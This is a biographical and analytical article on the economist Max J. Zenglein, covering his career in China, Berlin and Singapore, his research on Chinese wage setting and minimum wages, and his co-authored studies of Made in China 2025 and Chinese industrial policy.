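# Max J. Zenglein: career, research on China's economy and role in European debates

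## Education and career, from Shenzhen to Berlin and Singapore

Max J. Zenglein is an economist who studies China. Since July 2025 he has worked in Singapore for The Conference Board, a research organisation that serves its member companies. Before that he was chief economist of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin research institute on contemporary China. Much of his work there, often written with colleagues, dealt with Chinese industrial policy, the subsidies, state funds, purchasing rules and other measures the government uses to favour chosen industries or technologies. He also took part in the European debate over trade and investment with China. His first subject was Chinese wages and trade unions, which he wrote about while working in China for the German companies' business association.

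### Studies and the turn to China

Zenglein earned his doctorate at the University of Kassel. He also studied at the Berlin School of Economics and Law, the University of Hong Kong and the State University of New York at Buffalo. The Conference Board's staff profile, *Max J. Zenglein*, lists all four universities but gives no years. The author note to his 2018 book, reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, mentions degrees only from Buffalo, Berlin and Kassel. He may have studied in Hong Kong without taking a degree there, though a two-sentence author note is weak evidence for that.

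Shortly before Zenglein finished his economics studies, a professor asked whether he wanted to teach economics at a university in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province in south-west China. The German news publisher Table.Media reported this in a profile, *Max Zenglein* (2022). The question surprised him, because he knew China only from holidays around the turn of the millennium, when the general mood of a fresh start had fascinated him. But the offer suited him, and dealing with China professionally seemed the logical next step. The biographies that MERICS and The Conference Board have published do not include a teaching post in Chengdu.

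By June 2011 Zenglein was both a doctoral student at Kassel and an employee of the German Chamber of Commerce in Shenzhen, according to the contributor notes in *China's Labor Question* (2011), an essay collection edited by the Kassel political economist Christoph Scherrer. Zenglein wrote its chapter on minimum wages. He had published a working paper on Chinese unions in 2008, and he contributed regularly to a news column on the Pearl River Delta, the manufacturing region that includes Shenzhen.

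*Institutional Framework and Dysfunctionality of the Transitional Chinese Wage Bargaining Regime*, Zenglein's study of the laws, bodies and customs by which China sets wages, is almost certainly his doctoral thesis in print. The university library at Kassel files it as a book rather than a thesis, but lists the faculty of social sciences and an acceptance date of 29 October 2015, which fits the doctorate in political economy that his biographies place in that year. The publisher Rainer Hampp brought the book out on 17 December 2018.

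### Analyst for German business in China

The German Chamber of Commerce in China is a membership body that serves German companies operating in the country. It is part of AHK Greater China, which belongs to a worldwide network of German chambers abroad with 150 offices in 93 countries and regions. According to its *About Us*, AHK Greater China also includes a separate company that sells services such as company formation, accounting and help with personnel, and official delegations in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou that represent the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the umbrella organisation in Germany.

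The chamber now has more than 1,800 member companies, according to AHK Greater China's *German Chamber of Commerce in China*, and more than 1,200 of them are in east China, around Shanghai. Zenglein worked in Beijing, which belongs to the northern chapter, with nearly 500 members, and in Shenzhen, which belongs to the southern and south-western chapter, with a little over 200. These figures are recent, and the chamber may have been different when he was there. It holds events for members, briefs them on Chinese regulation and represents them to the authorities, and it counted roughly 100 meetings with government representatives in 2025. It also provides members with research, which was the part Zenglein worked on.

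His job was to follow macroeconomic conditions across greater China and survey German companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. This description comes from the author notes in Wübbeke, Meissner and colleagues' *Made in China 2025* (2016), the MERICS report on the Chinese government's 2015 plan to upgrade ten core industries. The Conference Board adds that he was responsible for the chamber's flagship reports on business confidence and the labour market.

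The confidence survey goes back to 2007. For a later edition, *German Business in China* (2020), the German Chamber of Commerce in China ran an online survey of all its member companies in mainland China for about six weeks in the summer of 2019. This kind of survey records what managers think of their business and the conditions around them. It does not directly cover Chinese firms, or German firms that stayed away or had already left, but it gives analysts the views of managers at a few hundred foreign-owned companies, which national statistics do not provide.

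The other series is a wage report, which the chamber has published every year since 2008 as a benchmark for executives and personnel managers, according to the page for its *Labor Market & Salary Report 2026/27* (2026). Only members receive the full version. Zenglein compiled the results and presented them to the press. In October 2013 the *China Daily* reporter Li Jiabao quoted him as the chamber's economic analyst for greater China in *Wage rises 'likely to moderate' in 2014* (2013), an article about that year's wage survey. He also used the work in his doctoral thesis, which contains a case study of wages at German companies in China.

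Published accounts differ on how long he was in China, partly because they count different things. The author note at AbeBooks says he worked as an economist in China for "nearly 10 years" but does not link that figure to an employer. Table.Media's *Max Zenglein*, a short entry in its 2025 list of notable people, says he spent ten years in Shenzhen and Beijing as an analyst for the chamber. MERICS's *Max J. Zenglein* cites "over ten years" of professional experience with China-related economic questions, which he could also have gained in Berlin.

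The author note is safer to rely on than Table.Media's account. It appeared with his own book, only a few years after he had left China, and it allows for work outside the chamber. Since he was at MERICS by December 2016, Table.Media's ten full years at the chamber would mean he started there by the end of 2006. That is possible, but the earliest dated record of him at the chamber is from 2011, in Scherrer, and the next is the 2013 newspaper article. The evidence supports only that he spent nearly ten years in China, a good part of them at the chamber.

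### MERICS

MERICS was a young institute when Zenglein arrived. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set it up in Berlin in 2013 because Germany had close economic and political ties with China but little research on the contemporary country. The foundation wanted a centre for research and discussion that would help decision makers assess what was happening in China. Ten years later, MERICS described itself in *Getting China right* as Europe's largest research institute on contemporary China, with an audience in politics, business, civil society and the media.

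MERICS's independence has mattered in disputes about its work, especially since China imposed sanctions on it in 2021. Its sole shareholder, Stiftung Mercator, provided 52.6 per cent of its funding in 2024, when its budget was about 3.96 million euros, according to MERICS's *Transparency*. The foundation has also promised 12 million euros for 2024 to 2028. In 2024 the German government decided to add 500,000 euros a year. The French and Japanese governments support the institute's research, and sponsors of individual projects in 2024 included several German ministries, the European Commission and two British government departments.

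Companies provide little of MERICS's funding. At the end of 2024 the institute had 56 members with privileged access to its expertise, 32 from the public sector and 24 from the private sector. Together they paid some 240,000 euros, about 6 per cent of the budget, and the private members paid roughly half of that, or 3 per cent of the budget. If funding could influence the institute's conclusions, the influence would more likely come from the foundation or a government.

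Under the principles in its *Governance*, MERICS accepts no funding that seeks to control the direction, content or findings of its research, and it keeps sole editorial control. It also treats the views in a publication as its authors' alone, so Zenglein's MERICS reports from these years represent the people who signed them, not the institute. MERICS advises the German parliament and government through its research. Like many other research institutes, it is on the German lobby register, where it has been listed since March 2022, though it says it does not lobby to influence specific legislation. The German government both funds the institute and is one of the main recipients of its advice. Written principles cannot fully remove that tension, but the published accounts let outsiders see how large it is.

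No biography from MERICS, Table.Media or The Conference Board gives the year Zenglein joined the institute or the dates of his promotions. He was still at the chamber in October 2013, and the December 2016 report by Wübbeke and colleagues lists him as a research associate, so he joined between those dates. He was the third of the report's five authors. The first two, Jost Wübbeke and Mirjam Meissner, headed the institute's economy and technology programme, so he began in a more junior position than the people who ran the research.

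Two years later he headed the economic research programme himself. He has that title in the author note at AbeBooks, and the book came out in December 2018, so he must have held the position by about then. His last title at the institute, before he left for The Conference Board in July 2025, was chief economist. *Max Zenglein*, an undated profile at the Brussels economics institute Bruegel, also gives him that title and links him to a closed-door event on population ageing and innovation in China. The promotion could have come at any time in the roughly six and a half years between the book and the move.

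Zenglein's research subjects changed along with his job titles. In 2016 he listed China's sector-specific and macroeconomic development, Chinese-German economic relations, and the labour market and employment. His later MERICS profile lists macroeconomic development, international trade and industrial policies, with a particular interest in China's economic system and in conditions in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It no longer includes labour, the subject of his doctorate. Some of this change probably reflects what the institute needed from a chief economist, but it also matches the course of his publications.

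He kept publishing at MERICS until shortly before he left. His trade and investment publications there in 2025 included an issue of its economic indicators written with François Chimits (25 April), a podcast on Chinese overcapacity with Jacob Gunter (2 May) and a co-written report (21 May).

### The Conference Board

In July 2025 Zenglein moved to Singapore. At The Conference Board, he is leader of the Economy, Strategy and Finance Center for Asia and senior economist for Asia Pacific, a field that reaches well beyond China. His stated interests again include labour markets, along with economic systems, industrial policy, globalisation and economic security, which means protecting an economy against coercion, supply cut-offs and the loss of critical technology.

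The Conference Board is much older than MERICS. A group of prominent American business leaders founded it on 5 May 1916 at a hotel in Bronxville, New York, at a time of labour unrest and growing inequality. They wanted a nonpartisan organisation that would use evidence to address such problems. A century later it had nearly 1,000 member companies and institutions, and offices from Beijing to Brussels. Business leaders still oversee it. In *Trustees*, the organisation compares their role to that of a for-profit company's board of directors, and defines its mission as helping members anticipate what is ahead, improve their performance and better serve society.

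This changes the audience for Zenglein's analysis. A policy institute advises on rules that will bind everyone. The 2016 report he worked on, for instance, urged European governments to rethink how they review foreign takeovers. A member company usually has a narrower question, such as whether to build its next plant in China or Vietnam, or how a new tariff will affect its suppliers, and it can act on the answer without persuading anyone else. The same finding about Chinese subsidies can help governments decide how to respond and companies decide how to do business around them.

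The two organisations also differ in how much influence they say members have. MERICS states that members have no influence on its strategic planning or its results. The Conference Board's *People. Insights. Trust* presents it as a strength that everything the organisation does "reflects the input of our members". The Conference Board also calls itself independent, nonpartisan and nonprofit, which need not be contradictory, because members can choose the questions without dictating the answers. Still, a reader of Zenglein's work from Singapore has reason to ask which questions companies wanted answered and which they had no interest in raising.

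The two employers overlap in whom they serve. The Conference Board issues policy statements as well as advice for executives, while MERICS has companies among its members, and the 2016 report contained recommendations for manufacturers and industry associations as well as governments. Zenglein had also spent years at the chamber producing research for its member companies. When he moved to Singapore, he had a long record of advising European governments, which he had not had in Shenzhen. Member companies with business in China may not have welcomed some of that advice.

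## Research on Chinese wages and trade unions

In his early research, Zenglein asked who sets wages in China, which has a labour market but no independent unions. Where unions are free, they bargain with employers, and the threat of a strike gives workers some bargaining power. The Chinese state stopped fixing pay but did not allow independent unions, so wages were left to employers, local officials and an official union federation. Zenglein wrote about the subject in 2008, in 2011 and in his doctoral study, and grew more pessimistic over the course of this work.

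### The official unions

Before the reforms that began in 1978, the state assigned urban workers to a work unit, which gave them a job for life, housing, schooling and basic health care. Pay followed a national scale based on seniority and formal qualifications and depended little on the firm's performance. The reforms dismantled this system. State firms gained more freedom over pay in the 1990s, and private firms multiplied. Skilled workers were scarce and did well, while a vast supply of rural migrants kept unskilled wages low. According to official data that Zenglein cited in his chapter for Scherrer's collection, 145 million workers had no formal contract in 2004.

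Zenglein (2008), in *Marketization of the Chinese labor market and the role of unions*, argued that marketization had given employers an advantage over workers and created the potential for social conflict. The government had begun trying to improve relations between the two sides, and the role of the unions was changing too. But the unions were not independent, and he thought this severely limited what they could achieve. The paper is only 31 pages long and draws on other scholars' studies of labour law, wage reform and union consultation. It also appeared in the year a new Labor Contract Law, the most important reform of the period, took effect, which was too early to judge the law.

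The All-China Federation of Trade Unions is China's only officially recognised union organisation. Siqi Luo, another contributor to Scherrer's collection, explained why it cannot act for workers against the state or employers. The federation depends on the state for its power and resources, and the state gives it only enough room to pacify workers. Inside companies, union officials cannot stand up to management. Employers and unions have signed millions of collective contracts, but most contain only general principles or repeat the law. Union officials sign them to meet quotas from above and employers sign them under pressure from local labour officials, usually without workers taking part.

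China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour-rights group, reached a similar judgement at about the time of Zenglein's paper. It found that the federation nearly always deferred to local government and management in disputes, although some grassroots unions showed signs of defending workers more firmly in 2008.

### The minimum wage in Guangzhou and Shenzhen

The government relied on minimum wages instead of allowing real bargaining. It introduced them in 1994 and tightened the rules in 2004 to guarantee a basic living standard and narrow the income gap. In "Fragmented Minimum Wage System", his chapter for Scherrer, Zenglein asked whether the policy achieved either goal. He used the regulations, official statistics, other researchers' surveys and his own interviews with managers, several of them at foreign-owned companies.

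Provinces and some cities set their own minimum wages using a method laid down in national law, and Zenglein counted 32 separate regimes. Rates also vary within provinces. In Guangdong in 2011, the monthly minimum was 1,320 yuan in Shenzhen and 850 yuan in the poorest areas. Local officials are supposed to consult the union federation and employers before sending a proposal to the labour ministry. In practice they decide in private, and outsiders cannot tell who influenced the decision.

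The main formula is short:

minimum wage = C × P + a

Here C is the monthly living cost of a person in the lowest income group, P is the number of people each employee supports, and a is an adjustment for public programmes such as pensions. A second method in the rules divides a poor person's food spending by the share of their budget that goes to food. Zenglein pointed out that this gives C again, so both methods produce the same wage. The wage therefore depends almost entirely on C, but the regulations give only loose guidance on how to calculate it, and the authorities do not publish their figures.

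So he estimated C himself. According to Guangdong's statistical yearbook, poor households spent about 28.5 per cent of the provincial average. Zenglein applied that share to average spending in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, which was 1,902 yuan per person a month in 2009, and got 542 yuan. Each employee supported 1.97 people, according to the yearbook, so with the adjustment at zero, the minimum wage should have been just over 1,067 yuan. Guangzhou's actual minimum in 2010 was 1,030 yuan. Shenzhen's was 1,100 yuan, above the calculated 1,007. But these calculations used the spending of poor households, the lowest benchmark available. Using the spending of the next group up would give about 1,200 yuan for Guangzhou and 1,131 for Shenzhen, more than the actual minimum in either city.

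Zenglein's calculation is a plausibility check, because no outsider knows which numbers the two cities used. He had to apply a provincial ratio to both cities, and the yearbook does not define its income groups.

Under the rules, the minimum wage should also equal 40 to 60 per cent of the average wage, a benchmark that is easier to check. Shenzhen's average was 4,224 yuan a month in 2010, so even the higher minimum of 2011 came to only 31 per cent. Reaching 40 per cent would have required a minimum of about 1,690 yuan. Zenglein calculated ratios of 22 per cent for Beijing and 28 per cent for Shanghai, which were also among the richest cities. Nationally, the ratio fell from 44 per cent in 1995 to 28 per cent in 2006, according to a Chinese research institute he cited. Minimum wages rose by almost 10 per cent a year in that period, but average wages rose faster.

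The decline is more certain than the exact percentages. Official average wages covered only "urban units", which employed 15.4 per cent of the workforce in 2008, and left out many low-paid people, so the true ratio was probably higher. The number of cities in the series also grew from 130 to 286, and the added cities may account for some of the decline.

Zenglein's interviews showed why even a large increase in the minimum wage could have little effect. For most factory workers, the minimum wage was only the base rate, and a machine operator could earn twice that with overtime and bonuses. Employers who had to raise the base rate could cut overtime or make bonuses harder to earn. Better-paid staff also used each increase to demand raises of their own, so the pay gap persisted.

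In 2010 Guangdong announced minimum wage rises averaging more than 20 per cent, but workers still went on strike without the federation's support, starting at a Honda plant in Foshan. Honda ended its dispute by raising basic pay by 47 per cent, and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn ended its own with a 66 per cent rise. Zenglein saw the strikes as a sign that the official rates were well below what workers expected. The settlements also suggest that at least these two companies could afford to pay well above those rates.

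Still, he ended the chapter on a hopeful note. Since 2008 more workers had contracts and knew their rights, and employers found it hard to ignore new minimum wage rates because the authorities announced them publicly. The minimum wage had gone from "a meaningless policy tool to one of greater relevance". In his introduction to the book, Scherrer concluded from this that further advances could be expected, a slightly stronger claim than Zenglein's.

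### The 2013 wage survey

For its 2013 wage survey, the German chamber collected answers from 287 firms, mainly in machinery, vehicles, electronics and consulting, between 19 August and 17 September. According to Li, the firms reported wage increases of 10.2 per cent for 2012 and 8.9 per cent for 2013, and expected 8.2 per cent for 2014, while nearly 90 per cent called rising labour costs a high or medium problem. Zenglein thought wage growth would settle at a lower level as the economy cooled. He did not expect the labour market to slacken much, because the population was ageing, fewer migrants were arriving and many applicants lacked the right skills.

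Official figures show that average pay for all urban workers rose by 11.9 per cent in 2012, according to Bloomberg (2014), and by 10 per cent in 2013 and 9 per cent in 2014, according to *Chinese wages continue to rise, though at a slower pace* (2015), a note from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. The German companies' increases were somewhat smaller each year but slowed in much the same way. A survey like this is therefore a reasonable guide to the trend, and a good guide to what foreign manufacturers paid. It cannot show what Chinese subcontractors paid, or what happened to migrants without contracts, who were central to Zenglein's work on minimum wages.

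The forecasts should be treated with more caution than the reported increases. The German Chamber of Commerce in China's *Labor Market & Salary Report 2021* (2021) gives the figure for 2014 as 8.8 per cent instead of 8.2, and it is unclear whether this is a revised forecast or what companies paid. The same slides show that firms forecast an increase of 3.79 per cent for 2021 and then paid 4.30 per cent.

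One finding of the 2013 survey seems inconsistent with the 2011 chapter. The companies expected the largest pay increases, 9.1 per cent, for blue-collar workers and the smallest, 7.9 per cent, for senior positions. These increases would begin to narrow the pay gap inside the firms in percentage terms, though a manager earning several times a worker's salary would still gain more money.

Of the 481 companies that took part in the 2021 edition, about 69 per cent rated individual negotiations as important or very important in setting pay. Only about 9 per cent said this of collective bargaining, and 8 per cent of the official trade union, which came last.

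### The doctoral study

In his doctoral study, Zenglein moved from the minimum wage to the whole wage bargaining regime. He examined its institutions and their political and economic context, paying particular attention to how unstable institutions can be in emerging economies. The case study of German companies provided evidence from inside firms. He then used a Keynesian approach to test whether the regime worked for the economy as a whole.

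Zenglein looked at inflation, nominal wages, productivity, consumption and wage dispersion together because Keynesian economists treat wages as both a cost to firms and a source of demand. Firms pass labour costs on in their prices, so the key figure is labour cost per unit of output, which rises at roughly the rate of wage growth minus productivity growth. If productivity rises by 7 per cent a year and the government wants 3 per cent inflation, wages should rise by about 10 per cent. Faster wage growth pushes inflation above the target, while slower growth holds back prices and consumer spending. Wage dispersion also affects consumer spending, because poorer households spend more of each extra yuan.

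He concluded that the Chinese system performed poorly and lacked a strong institutional structure. Some of the reasons appear in his earlier work. In the 2011 chapter he cited a study of 28 industries in which productivity more than quintupled between 1994 and 2005 while labour costs only tripled, so that the labour cost of each unit of output fell by 43 per cent. In the 2013 survey, by contrast, wages at foreign-owned companies had been rising faster than productivity since 2011. The two findings cover different groups of firms, so they do not form a single series, but both are what one would expect if no institution ties wages to productivity and pay depends mainly on how scarce workers are.

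Unions and employers' associations can provide that link if they bargain for large parts of the economy. This requires representatives whom workers trust and who can call a strike. An organisation with that kind of following would be a centre of power outside the Communist Party. Zenglein saw some progress, especially in coordination, but he judged that the system's design was still subordinate to the Party's main goal of defending its one-party rule, and he thought a more functional system unlikely as long as that was so.

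Whether Chinese wage setting is "dysfunctional", as Zenglein judged it, depends on the standard used. Many mainstream economists would say that low wages helped China, because high profits and the savings of the rich paid for investment. Hansjörg Herr, who wrote the opening chapter of Scherrer's book, rejected this view. He credited China's growth to credit expansion and a dynamic private sector, and saw inequality as a threat to domestic consumption. A reader who sides with the mainstream economists can accept most of Zenglein's description of Chinese wage setting without agreeing that it is dysfunctional.

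### Wages and consumption since 2011

Later evidence on pay fits the hopeful ending of 2011 better than it fits the doctoral study. BOFIT put average wage growth at more than 15 per cent a year over the decade to 2014, and with inflation below 2 per cent in 2014, that year's rise was large in real terms as well. The minimum wage also had more effect than its low level suggests. *Firm Response to Competitive Shocks*, a study of Chinese manufacturers from 2002 to 2008, found that increases in the minimum wage led firms to replace labour with capital, slowed employment growth and sped up productivity growth. These effects were strongest among less productive private and foreign-owned firms and did not appear in state-owned enterprises. The changes in production suggest that the affected firms could not ignore the minimum wage, though slower employment growth hurt the workers they would otherwise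 have hired.

Zenglein's pessimism about the unions has held up. In 2010, when Guangdong and Shenzhen were drafting new rules on collective bargaining, he doubted the rules would achieve much. Labour groups outside the federation essentially did the union's job for a while, according to China Labour Bulletin, until the authorities cracked down on them in the mid-2010s.

Consumption data also fit his verdict better than his earlier hopes. Household spending made up a little over a third of China's economy around 2010 and still only about two-fifths in the early 2020s, which is low by international standards. Wage setting only partly explains this, since households also save heavily because public welfare is limited. But years of fast wage growth did not make consumers the main source of demand, and weak consumer demand later became part of Europe's complaint about Chinese exports.

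Wage growth has since slowed. In AHK Greater China's survey of 571 companies, *Companies Take a Conservative Approach to HR Planning* (2026), German firms reported an average pay rise of 2.98 per cent for 2026. They expected 2.95 per cent for 2027, the first forecast below 3 per cent since the series began. If scarce labour did more than the unions to raise pay in the earlier years, Chinese workers have little else to support their wages when employers no longer compete to hire them.

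## Analysis of China's industrial policy

Zenglein's early research dealt with Chinese wages, and rising wages were one reason the Chinese government wanted better factories. Its leaders feared losing simple manufacturing to cheaper neighbours before China could compete with Germany or Japan in advanced products. In 2015 they responded with Made in China 2025, a plan for ten industries, including cars, aircraft, ships, railway equipment, medical devices, robots and information technology. Between 2016 and 2026 Zenglein co-wrote four long studies of the plan and the policies that followed it.

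### How Made in China 2025 works

For the first of these studies, Wübbeke and colleagues used Chinese policy documents, data on patents and subsidies, and interviews with more than 60 experts. They found most Chinese factories far behind. By their count, China had 19 industrial robots for every 10,000 industrial workers in 2015, against 301 in Germany and 531 in South Korea. Few managers felt an urgent need to modernise, because labour was still fairly cheap and political protection spared many firms from real competition. The push for modern equipment therefore came mainly from the government.

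The plan's central aim was technology substitution, or replacing foreign technology with Chinese technology, first at home and later abroad. The plan gives few figures for this, but it does call for Chinese suppliers to hold 70 per cent of the home market for core components and basic materials by 2025. A separate technology roadmap adds targets for individual products: 40 per cent for mobile phone chips, 70 per cent for industrial robots and 80 per cent for renewable energy equipment. The 2016 report is inconsistent on robots, since its robot chapter gives the target as 80 per cent and applies the 70 per cent to robots' core components.

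The industry ministry insisted that the roadmap was a scientific document with no bearing on policy, but Ma Kai, the deputy prime minister in charge of the plan, had endorsed it. Its status matters because World Trade Organization rules limit governments' ability to require local content. Wübbeke and colleagues suspected that ministries used semi-official papers to tell companies the targets without openly breaking those rules.

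The money came from every level of government. A national chip fund had 139 billion yuan (about 19 billion euros), and a new fund for advanced manufacturing had 20 billion yuan. The paper compares these sums with the 200 million euros the German government had provided for research on networked factories. The comparison is uneven because the Chinese funds buy stakes in companies and the German money paid for research, but the difference in scale is still very large. According to the paper, 21 cities and five provinces had promised nearly 40 billion yuan for robots alone. Many local governments paid 15 to 30 per cent of a robot's price, and in some cases the subsidies to maker and buyer together equalled the full price.

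Foreign suppliers' access to the Chinese market depended on how much China still needed them. In 2016 the government welcomed foreign makers of robots and machine tools because Chinese firms could not yet replace them. In information technology, rules favouring "secure and controllable" products already kept many foreign products out. Zenglein and his co-authors expected similar barriers for factory technology once Chinese suppliers caught up.

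Chinese companies could also buy technology they could not yet develop. In the late 1990s two state-owned firms took over the American magnet maker Magnequench, copied its plant in China and closed the one in the United States. China later became the world's largest producer of permanent magnets. By 2015 the state's role in such deals was harder to see. When JAC Capital bought a business from the Dutch chipmaker NXP that year, a state investment vehicle owned 51 per cent of JAC, although a company in the chain of owners described itself as private.

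### The exposure chart and the forecast

To estimate which countries had most to lose, the paper charts manufacturing's share of each economy against high-tech industries' share of that manufacturing. If both shares are high, a large part of the economy is in the industries China wants to enter. South Korea, Germany, Japan, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Italy were the most exposed.

The chart measures what a country would have at stake if the plan succeeded. It does not account for how good the country's companies are, how much they sell in China or whether Chinese firms make similar products, so two countries at the same point on the chart could fare very differently.

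The authors predicted that a few companies would succeed but that broad upgrading would fail. The "frontrunners", such as the appliance maker Haier and the machinery maker Sany, had begun to automate for commercial reasons before the plan existed, and would soon compete worldwide. The "hopefuls" might follow if officials carried out the policy well. The "latecomers", by far the largest group, had neither the equipment nor the incentive to modernise and would gain almost nothing.

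Part of the reason was that local officials chased numerical targets and copied each other's projects, often without asking what companies could use. Local plans added up to a robot industry worth 716 billion yuan by 2020, while the industry ministry expected a market of about 130 billion. China had more than 800 registered robot companies, and many existed only to collect subsidies. Zenglein and his co-authors still expected Chinese robot makers to catch up faster than developers of industrial software, because software is costly to replace once a factory's whole operation depends on it.

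### The plan without its name

As foreign criticism of Made in China 2025 grew, Chinese leaders stopped mentioning the plan. In July 2019, Zenglein and his MERICS colleague Anna Holzmann reported in *Evolving Made in China 2025* that the plan's name and phrases such as "self-sufficiency rate" had largely disappeared from policy papers. Prime Minister Li Keqiang left the plan out of that year's report to the National People's Congress.

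They called this a tactical move, because work on the plan had sped up. By the end of 2018 the government had issued 445 documents on carrying it out, and had announced about 90 per cent of nearly 4,000 pilot projects in the previous two years. They could not say how much this cost. More than 1,800 government investment funds reportedly had about three trillion yuan in March 2018, but local authorities tended to exaggerate what they had raised, and funds often spent much less than they had pledged.

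Zenglein and Holzmann thought China's leaders were trying to optimise a hybrid state-capitalist system. Private companies contributed most of the new business models, while the state contributed money and direction. In telecommunications, aviation, shipbuilding and other key industries, state-owned enterprises still earned about 83 per cent of revenue. Private companies looking for profit had developed uses for artificial intelligence, facial recognition and digital payments, and the government had helped by regulating them lightly. The 2016 report had paid more attention to private firms that were reluctant to modernise. Zenglein and Holzmann saw private business as essential to the plan, but thought the government had not resolved the contradiction between strengthening markets and strengthening the state.

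They also saw two kinds of technological ambition. In older fields such as aircraft and machine tools, Chinese firms were content with products good enough to close the gap. In newer fields such as AI and electric-car batteries, where no foreign company had a long lead, China wanted to be first. Seven of the ten largest makers of these batteries in 2017 were Chinese. But the newer industries still needed foreign chips, and American measures against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei had shown how easily another government could cut off the supply.

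### How the Party steers companies

By 2023 the light regulation had ended. In *The Party Knows Best* (2023), Zenglein and fellow MERICS analyst Jacob Gunter described an economy in which the Communist Party expected every important company to serve national goals. The first of those goals was self-reliance, meaning less dependence on foreign technology and suppliers. This went further than replacing foreign technology, which could be justified as a way to catch up and win markets. The leadership now wanted to ensure that no other country could hold China back by denying it technology, resources, capital or customers.

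Companies that did not comply faced crackdowns, blocked stock market listings and sudden enforcement of regulations. Useful companies received subsidies, cheap loans, easier listings and protection from foreign competitors. The state also held "golden shares" in some firms, which gave it a veto over their decisions, and officials passed on informal instructions in private. According to MERICS's *The party state's emerging toolkit gets companies in line*, a chapter of the same report, President Xi Jinping seemed to care less about who owned a firm than about how it could serve his goals.

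The report's company studies show how differently this worked in practice:

| Company | Treatment | What the government wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, internet group | Severe regulatory pressure | Business lines that serve national goals, above all self-reliance |
| Tencent, internet and games group | A long freeze on approvals for new games | Less gaming and more work on missing technology |
| Huawei, telecoms company | Support and protection | Chinese replacements for foreign technology |
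| BYD, carmaker | Local subsidies and favourable public purchasing | A strong electric-car industry |
| GAC-Toyota, Chinese-Japanese joint venture | Mostly left alone | Jobs, training and tax revenue |

Huawei and BYD are weak evidence that the government can steer companies, because Zenglein and Gunter say both already shared its goals. Alibaba is a better test because it split itself into six businesses after the crackdown, which Zenglein and Gunter saw as a move towards the Party's goals. The split may also have had other causes, since companies break themselves up to raise money or please shareholders too. The freeze on new games is clearer evidence, since it held back one of Tencent's best businesses for political reasons.

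Zenglein and Gunter thought this model had real successes but was expensive. A Chinese component that replaces an import makes the country safer from sanctions, but it adds little to productivity if the imported part did the same job. Productivity growth was stalling despite all the new technology, and household consumption remained weak. Zenglein and Gunter did not expect Xi to change course because of these problems, and advised governments and companies to plan accordingly.

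### The 2016 forecast ten years on

The forecast was right about the leading companies but underestimated how many industries they would come to dominate. Andreas Mischer reviewed all ten industries for MERICS in *Made in China 2025 – Successful Enough to Make an Industrial-Policy Sequel Credible* (2025). Chinese makers of electric and other new energy vehicles held 90 per cent of their home market in early 2024. The state railway manufacturer CRRC had half the world market in 2022, and Chinese companies made 80 per cent of the world's solar panels.

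Results were weaker where the technology was hardest to copy. Chinese firms held 48 per cent of the home market for industrial robots in 2024, up from about 30 per cent in 2015 but short of the 70 per cent target. China's new passenger jet, the C919, relied heavily on foreign parts. Chinese companies had not mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips.

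The prediction that broad upgrading would fail has held up less well. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China (2025), in *Made in China 2025: The Cost of Technological Leadership*, found that China had missed some targets but made significant progress in modernising across manufacturing. In 2024 China had more robots per 10,000 workers than Germany. The rise from the 2016 report's figure of 19 may look steeper than it was, because that figure counted migrant workers, whom the usual robot statistics left out. An average can also hide many backward factories if a few others are highly automated. Even so, few readers of the 2016 report would have expected China to overtake Germany by 2024.

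In *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026) found that the number of products for which China supplied more than half of world exports rose from 192 in 2021 to 315 in 2024. They also found stagnant productivity growth, falling company profits and weak private investment. Mischer put the share of industrial companies that were losing money at 20 per cent or more. The 2016 paper was therefore too pessimistic about how widely Chinese factories would modernise, but right that much of the spending would be wasteful.

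The US Chamber of Commerce commissioned the Rhodium report and wrote its preface, in which it reprints the 2016 exposure chart and calls the early warnings "if anything, measured". The Chamber is not neutral, since it had issued a similar warning in 2017. Rhodium's own estimate gives the chart better support. Rhodium estimates that up to 650 billion dollars of G7 exports could be exposed by 2030 if China keeps gaining market share at the current pace, with cars, machinery and chemicals especially at risk. The 2016 report had named the same three industries.

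Chinese policy has also moved beyond the original ten industries. Zenglein and Alexander Brown published a comment on this in June 2025, listed on MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page as "Beyond Made in China 2025 – China's dream of broad-based industrial greatness". The title puts broad upgrading, the part of the plan that was expected to fail in the 2016 report, at the centre of China's ambitions. Mischer likewise found that the government now wanted to keep even simple manufacturing at home, since losing it would create new dependence on other countries. Boullenois and colleagues called the result an "industrial policy of everything" and described AI as a central pillar of it, with public purchasing and state-owned companies creating demand for new products as well as paying for research.

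### China's reply

Chinese officials reject the charge that the plan discriminates. Liang (2020), in *What Happened to "Made in China 2025"?*, quotes Xie Guobin of the industry ministry, who said in 2017 that the plan's measures applied to domestic and foreign businesses and that "all companies will be treated equally". Xie also said that state support for high technology was common around the world.

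He had a point about state support. Germany paid for similar research, and Zenglein and Holzmann traced China's approach partly to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. His claim of equal treatment is much harder to accept, because a target for Chinese suppliers' market share cannot apply equally to their foreign competitors. In January 2017 the ministry helped choose 104 "industrial champions", all of them Chinese. The German brake maker Knorr-Bremse also complained that at least 11 Chinese cities had marked down foreign-invested bidders in railway tenders. Knorr-Bremse had an interest in making this complaint, but it was referring to written tender rules.

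*Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) describes how Tesla got tax reductions, subsidised land and favourable loans for its Shanghai factory after 2018. In return, it had to buy local parts, which helped build up suppliers that Chinese carmakers could also use. The government hoped that competition from Tesla would force those carmakers to improve. This fits the 2016 report's account, in which foreign companies are welcome while China can learn from them, better than it fits Xie's.

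### How technology is meant to pass between industries

Most of the 2026 paper is about how Chinese officials think industrial policy should work. Zenglein wrote it after moving to Singapore, with Robin Schindowski of KU Leuven in Belgium and Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of MERICS. They read Chinese-language policy documents from 2006 onwards, along with work by influential Chinese economists and research institutes. They then used a database at Leiden University to check which initiatives were important enough to include. These sources are good evidence of what the government intends, but the paper does not test whether the government's policies caused any industry's success.

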